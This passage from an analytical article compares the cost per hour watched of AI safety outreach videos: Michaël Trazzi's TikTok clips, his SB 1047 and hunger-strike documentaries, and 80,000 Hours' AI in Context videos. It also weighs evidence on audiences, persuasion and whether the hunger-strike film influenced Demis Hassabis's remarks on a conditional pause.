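In *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, published a few days after the ranking, Trazzi argued that if Abramovitch wanted videos to lead to action, he should measure that action. He proposed replacing viewer-minutes with views multiplied by the share of views that lead to a requested action. His strongest example was the Siliconversations video made solely to get viewers to email their representatives through a tool from the campaign group ControlAI. A video that the animation channel Rational Animations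 made with ControlAI got about 18 times as many views, 1.4 million, but led to far fewer emails, according to what Trazzi heard from both organisations.

The comparison shows that a view count is a poor measure of whether viewers act, but the proposed formula would give Trazzi's own clips a score of zero. They didn't ask viewers to do anything, so their rate of successful requests was zero. He also suggested extra credit for original content, which would count against clips of other people's interviews.

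Trazzi called a formula based only on actions "a bit short-sighted", since a video can be the first step in a career change that takes years. He preferred to compare creators only with others doing the same job, such as introducing newcomers or informing people in the field. That would be fairer to the creators, but it wouldn't help a donor with $30,000 choose between three months of clips and a few long interviews, which was the sort of choice the ranking was supposed to inform.

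The simpler metric, viewer-minutes per dollar with no adjustment for quality, was still used after the dispute. Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, advertised a fellowship for AI safety video makers by saying that each dollar yields an average of about 120 viewer-minutes. Trazzi's clips yielded 160.

### Who was watching

Trazzi had hoped to reach young people like Alice Blair, but 88% of his TikTok audience were over 25 and 61% over 35. A third lived in the United States, and more than half lived there or in other rich countries such as Britain and Australia.

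Trazzi used these figures to argue for an audience score of 3 instead of 2, which was modest by one standard Abramovitch and Chen had considered. Scoring audiences by income relative to the world average would give the average American a 7, so the American third of Trazzi's viewers alone would contribute 2.3. They dropped the idea partly because they would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a mid-level property developer in Miami. An audience mostly over 35 is disappointing if the aim is to recruit researchers, but it looks better if the aim is to inform voters.

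Abramovitch's evidence about audiences was also thin. Miles got a 12 largely because nearly all of about 50 people thought of him first when asked to name AI safety YouTubers, and three said they worked in the field because of his videos. Abramovitch had found 46 of the 50 at Mox and at a regular social event called Taco Tuesday, and he conceded a bias towards San Francisco and AI safety. Trazzi pointed out that even if promising people have watched Miles, it doesn't follow that most of his viewers are promising.

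The best data on how TikTok viewers behaved come from Trazzi's top clip, of Eric Schmidt. It had 1.4 million TikTok views by mid-September, and 11,000 people followed Trazzi after it, equal to about 0.8% of views. Trazzi reported that 15.5% of viewers watched the entire clip, but in the same comment he put retention at 18% at the halfway point and 10% at the end. He didn't explain the difference between the two completion figures, which imply either 217,000 or 140,000 complete viewings.

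The difference matters for his reply to Nanda that most viewer-minutes come from people who watch to the end. If the clip lasts three minutes and 15.5% of viewers finished it, he is right as long as the 82% who left in the first half stayed for less than about 30 seconds on average. If only 10% finished, that average would have to be below about 9 seconds. On either figure, most people who saw the clip fit Nanda's description of an idle scroller, but a six-figure number of complete viewings is still a lot for a talk about where AI is heading.

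### What later studies tested

None of these numbers measures whether anyone changed their mind. In the September thread, the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles about AI risk in the press, said his organisation surveys people who have seen an article or video and counts how many change their view on whether AI could threaten humanity's existence. On average 22% did, and the change persisted. He suggested using the same method for social media. It would probably overstate a TikTok clip's effect, because people taking a survey have a reason to watch to the end.

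*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that the median estimate of the risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70% after a book talk and discussion at Harvard. Views shifted more among people who knew less about the subject. That fits Trazzi's hope of influencing newcomers, but the attendees had chosen to spend an evening on AI risk, and half of them already put the risk at 50% or more.

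The evidence from short-form feeds themselves is about other topics. *Keepin' It Reel* had 12 regular users of TikTok and Instagram Reels keep diaries for two weeks, and all 12 reported videos that had influenced their views. Most of these videos had simply turned up in their feeds, and few participants checked the claims in them. So idle scrolling doesn't rule out persuasion, but 12 self-reports can't establish how common it is.

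If short clips do persuade viewers, those about AI risk face strong competition from other complaints about AI. *Memes > Doom*, an analysis of roughly 25,000 AI videos posted on YouTube and TikTok in 2026, found that the largest group of negative videos complained about AI ruining art, and that existential risk was less prominent. A viewer whose feed moves towards criticism of AI after one of Trazzi's clips may mostly get videos about art.

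An experiment registered in June 2026, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, comes closer to what donors would need. It randomly assigns participants to one of three video conditions and then measures their views, including on AI regulation. Most of its other questions concern jobs, income and taxes, so even a clear result would be more relevant to Trazzi's clip on workers who cannot retrain than to his clips on losing control of AI.

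## The clips compared with Trazzi's documentaries, 2024 to 2026

Trazzi finished one documentary shortly before he started posting clips every day, and released a second one four months after the dispute over the clips' value. Both were original films with hired editors, so they show what his spending produced when he wasn't making clips from other people's interviews.

The first documentary is about SB 1047, the California AI bill. Trazzi planned to make the film in 6 weeks for $55,000, but it took 27 weeks and $157,000. California's governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, while Trazzi was still filming, so the film could only influence later laws. Trazzi released it on YouTube on 5 May 2025.

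Trazzi's *SB-1047 Documentary Post-mortem* reports 20,000 YouTube views and 2,500 hours of watch time there, or 7.5 minutes per view. It also reports 100,000 views on X but gives no watch time for them. He put the YouTube watch percentage at 25%, which implies a film of about half an hour. That is twice the percentage he reported for his most viewed podcasts, so the people who started the film watched a reasonable share of it, but too few people started it.

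Much of the delay came from raising money and hiring people in stages. In November Trazzi rushed to finish a rough cut for The Curve, an AI conference, using an editor and software he later dropped, and much of that work was no use afterwards. In December he looked for a full-time editor, but the Los Angeles wildfires delayed the editor in January. After more funding arrived, he had seven people working full-time through February and March. He spent most of April waiting for distributors. He wrote that the *New York Times* and *Wired* were interested but that the film didn't fit their publication policies.

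He raised about $143,000 and was $14,000 short. His pay was about 9% of the total, or roughly $520 a week. That was a quarter of what he later charged for clips.

Trazzi wrote that next time he would arrange distribution first, spend more on marketing and have the whole team ready at the start, which he thought would have saved two months. He thought working in person would have saved another month. He would also spend more of the opening explaining what AI safety is and why anyone should care about regulating AI, because many YouTube viewers had never heard of SB 1047. He suspected that people don't expect to watch a film on YouTube, though other half-hour videos about AI risk have since drawn millions of views there.

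### The hunger-strike film

In September 2025 Trazzi led a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind. According to Stop The AI Race, the campaign group he speaks for, the main demand was that DeepMind stop developing more powerful models if every other leading company did the same. Trazzi released a 22-minute film about the strike on 8 January 2026, with a short post called *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*. The film's grant page mistakenly dates the strike to 2024.

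Trazzi had budgeted $7,650 for an editor and a scriptwriter. In his final report, he put the film's cost at about $13,500: $8,000 for editing, $1,500 for the script, and $4,000 for a thumbnail, sound mixing and voice-over, which he hadn't budgeted for. Donors covered $4,500 of the total. The film still went over budget by much less than the first one, both in dollars and as a percentage.

The film had 87,000 views and 2,600 hours of watch time. It had more than four times the views of the SB 1047 film but almost the same number of hours, because the average view lasted only 1 minute 48 seconds, or 8% of its length. Viewers watched a larger percentage of Trazzi's three-hour podcasts. The film had 900 likes, about 1% of views. His report doesn't include how viewers found the film, so it's hard to tell whether it lost people who were interested or YouTube showed it to people who weren't.

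### What an hour of viewing cost

Cost per hour watched is a rough way to compare the films with the clips. Trazzi counted 4.15 million minutes watched on the clips between 15 June and 10 September 2025, or about 69,000 hours. The clips cost $26,000, including all 13 weeks of his time, which comes to about $0.38 per hour watched.

The table also includes the first two long videos from AI in Context, a YouTube channel run by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. The first retells the *AI 2027* scenario, and the second is about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, calling itself MechaHitler in July 2025.

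| Production | Cost | Hours watched | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 film | $157,000, including about $14,000 for Trazzi | 2,500 | $63 |
| Hunger-strike film | $13,500, excluding Trazzi's time | 2,600 | $5.20 |
| Trazzi's clips | $26,000, all of it his time | 69,000 | $0.38 |
| AI in Context, first video | $160,000, including staff time | 1.4 million | $0.11 |
| AI in Context, second video | $174,000, including staff time | 419,000 | $0.42 |

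80,000 Hours puts the cost of the second video at $0.39 per hour watched, slightly less than its own totals imply. These figures date from December 2025. 80,000 Hours later reported that the first video had passed 10 million views and the second 3 million, so the cost per hour watched has fallen for both.

The hunger-strike film's figure is too low because it leaves out Trazzi's time. At his clip rate of $2,000 a week, each week of work adds about $0.77 per hour watched, so two months would more than double the cost. The clips' figure also leaves out the cost of recording the interviews, which somebody else paid. A donor can reasonably ignore that cost, since the interviews existed anyway, but a film-maker has to pay for new footage.

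AI in Context's first video cost almost the same as the SB 1047 film and got 560 times as many hours of viewing. 80,000 Hours had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. With the same watch time per view, each hour would have cost about $20 at 50,000 views and $68 at 15,000, slightly more than an hour of Trazzi's film cost. The actual cost of 11 cents per hour therefore mostly reflects one video's unexpected popularity, and is a weaker guide to what a donor should expect from the next $160,000 documentary.

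AI in Context's second video also passed a million views, so its success wasn't all luck. The team had sent the first video to a newsletter list of 500,000 people and kept testing titles and thumbnails after both launches. That fits Trazzi's regret about marketing better than his theory that YouTube is the wrong place for a film. Viewers watched 29% of the first video, not much more than the 25% he got.

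The clips were safer to fund than any one film, because Trazzi could post dozens without knowing in advance which would work. But the clips also depended partly on hits, and one brought in almost half the views in the first two weeks of the grant.

### What an hour leaves out

An hour of viewing took about 75 views of the clips, at 48 seconds each, compared with 33 views of the hunger-strike film, eight of the SB 1047 film, and between six and seven of AI in Context's first video. Anyone who thinks an argument takes several minutes to absorb will value an hour of the last two more than an hour of the clips or the hunger-strike film.

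An hour of viewing cost about 165 times as much for the SB 1047 film as for the clips. A minute of Robert Miles's videos was worth only 120 minutes of Trazzi's clips even by Abramovitch and Austin's quality scores, which rated TikTok harshly. So on YouTube viewing alone, the film was worse value for money than the clips by either side's scores in the September dispute. It could still have been worth the money if it influenced a few people with power. Trazzi was discussing a screening at the UK Parliament and wanted to show the film to lawmakers there and in the United States, but both plans depended on more funding.

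The comparison with the hunger-strike film is closer. An hour of viewing cost 14 times as much for the film as for the clips, not counting Trazzi's time. If a minute of the film was worth as much as a minute of *The Cognitive Revolution*, Abramovitch's scores would make it 24 times as valuable as a minute of clips, and the film would be more cost-effective as long as Trazzi spent less than about five weeks on it. By Trazzi's revised scores, the ratio is only 2.4, and the clips are easily more cost-effective. His September argument for the clips therefore counts against his next film, unless the film had an effect that watch time doesn't measure.

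80,000 Hours is no more certain about the value of its spending on video. Its staff guessed that an hour spent watching its videos is worth between 1/300 and 1/3 as much as an hour spent reading its website. They didn't have good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed what anyone did.

### Did the film influence Demis Hassabis?

Trazzi thinks his film had an effect that watch time doesn't measure. The main impact he listed in his final report was that Hassabis "said he would pause if everyone else also pauses" about two weeks after the release. Trazzi had received many comments from friends at DeepMind, so he assumed people inside the company had watched the film. He suggested that this had put pressure on Hassabis or led a journalist to ask him about pausing.

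Hassabis said something close to this at the World Economic Forum in Davos, when Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. He replied, "I think so," according to a passage from Robert Wright's newsletter that New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reprints. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) dates the interview to 20 January, 12 days after the film.

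Advocating a pause is weaker than promising one, and Hassabis added a condition that Trazzi's summary leaves out. He said it would be no use for one company, one country or even the West to stop unless the whole world agreed on at least some minimum standards. Wright thought the answer was easy to give because nobody expects all the other companies to agree soon.

The timing is weak evidence that the film caused it. Hassabis said he was already on record about what he wanted, and that he had long dreamed of researchers working together on the last steps to human-level AI in an international body like CERN, the physics laboratory. If so, Chang's question may only have drawn out a view he already held. Limits on AI were also being discussed elsewhere that week. In Albergotti's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (2026), Hassabis told the news site Semafor that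 shortages of parts such as memory chips were slowing the industry down, which might act as a natural guardrail. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also talked in Davos about what he might do if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race.

Even if protesters influenced Hassabis's answer, the film may not have. *The Verge*, *The Telegraph*, *Le Monde* and Sky News had covered the strike four months earlier. In 2025, British parliamentarians also signed an open letter to Hassabis organised by the campaign group PauseAI. In its own account, Stop The AI Race links his answer to the September protest's demand and doesn't mention the film.

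Looking for effects afterwards can also mislead. Hassabis gives many interviews, and Trazzi would probably also have counted a friendly remark in February or March, or one from another senior person at DeepMind. With that many chances, an encouraging remark was likely to turn up whether or not anyone had watched.

Trazzi doesn't cite a statement from Chang that the film or the strike prompted her question, or an earlier interview in which Hassabis turned down the same proposal. Either would be better evidence. The comments from his friends suggest that some people at DeepMind saw the film, but his friends are the employees most likely to watch it and tell him so.

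A journalist who watched all 22 minutes while preparing for Davos would add very little to the film's 2,600 hours of watch time, but could matter more than everyone else who watched. The low total is therefore not a good reason to dismiss the idea. Abramovitch and Austin's audience score could account for such a viewer in principle, but nobody can assign the score without knowing who watched.

In July 2026, Hassabis went further. He proposed a US standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch, and a coordinated slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. Several influential researchers had already published a proposal for an internationally coordinated delay, so the film is even less likely to have prompted this change than to have prompted his answer in Davos.

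### The clip channel after September 2025

Trazzi's last update on the clip grant covers the two weeks to 7 September 2025. By then he had 18,000 TikTok followers and had collected about 5 million views on TikTok and YouTube in four weeks. As of 25 November 2026, neither the page for *Grow an AI Safety TikTok Channel* nor the latest entries on his Manifund profile included a later total. The profile has a final report for the hunger-strike film but none for the clips, although the clip grant was six times the $4,950 he requested to finish the film.

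That leaves the second half of the experiment without results. The $29,700 was enough to pay Trazzi until late November 2025. He needed another 1.5 million views to reach his lower target for the year and 5 million to reach his higher one. At the pace of those four weeks, he would have got there by early October. Spartz had said he wouldn't be surprised to see 10 million views a month within a few months. Neither man has published a figure that would show whether the clips reached these levels, and Trazzi hasn't reported whether he kept posting daily or moved on to Instagram as planned.

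The hunger strike took place during the weeks the grant was meant to cover, so it may have interrupted the clips. Trazzi may also have reported to someone else, since he had lowered his Manifund goal, saying other funding would follow.

Trazzi's public work in 2026 was mostly protest. In *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, Campbell (2026) reported on a San Francisco march in March 2026, where Trazzi spoke for Stop The AI Race. When the group advertised its next march, it cited Hassabis's answer in Davos and asked the head of every leading AI company to commit publicly to a conditional pause.
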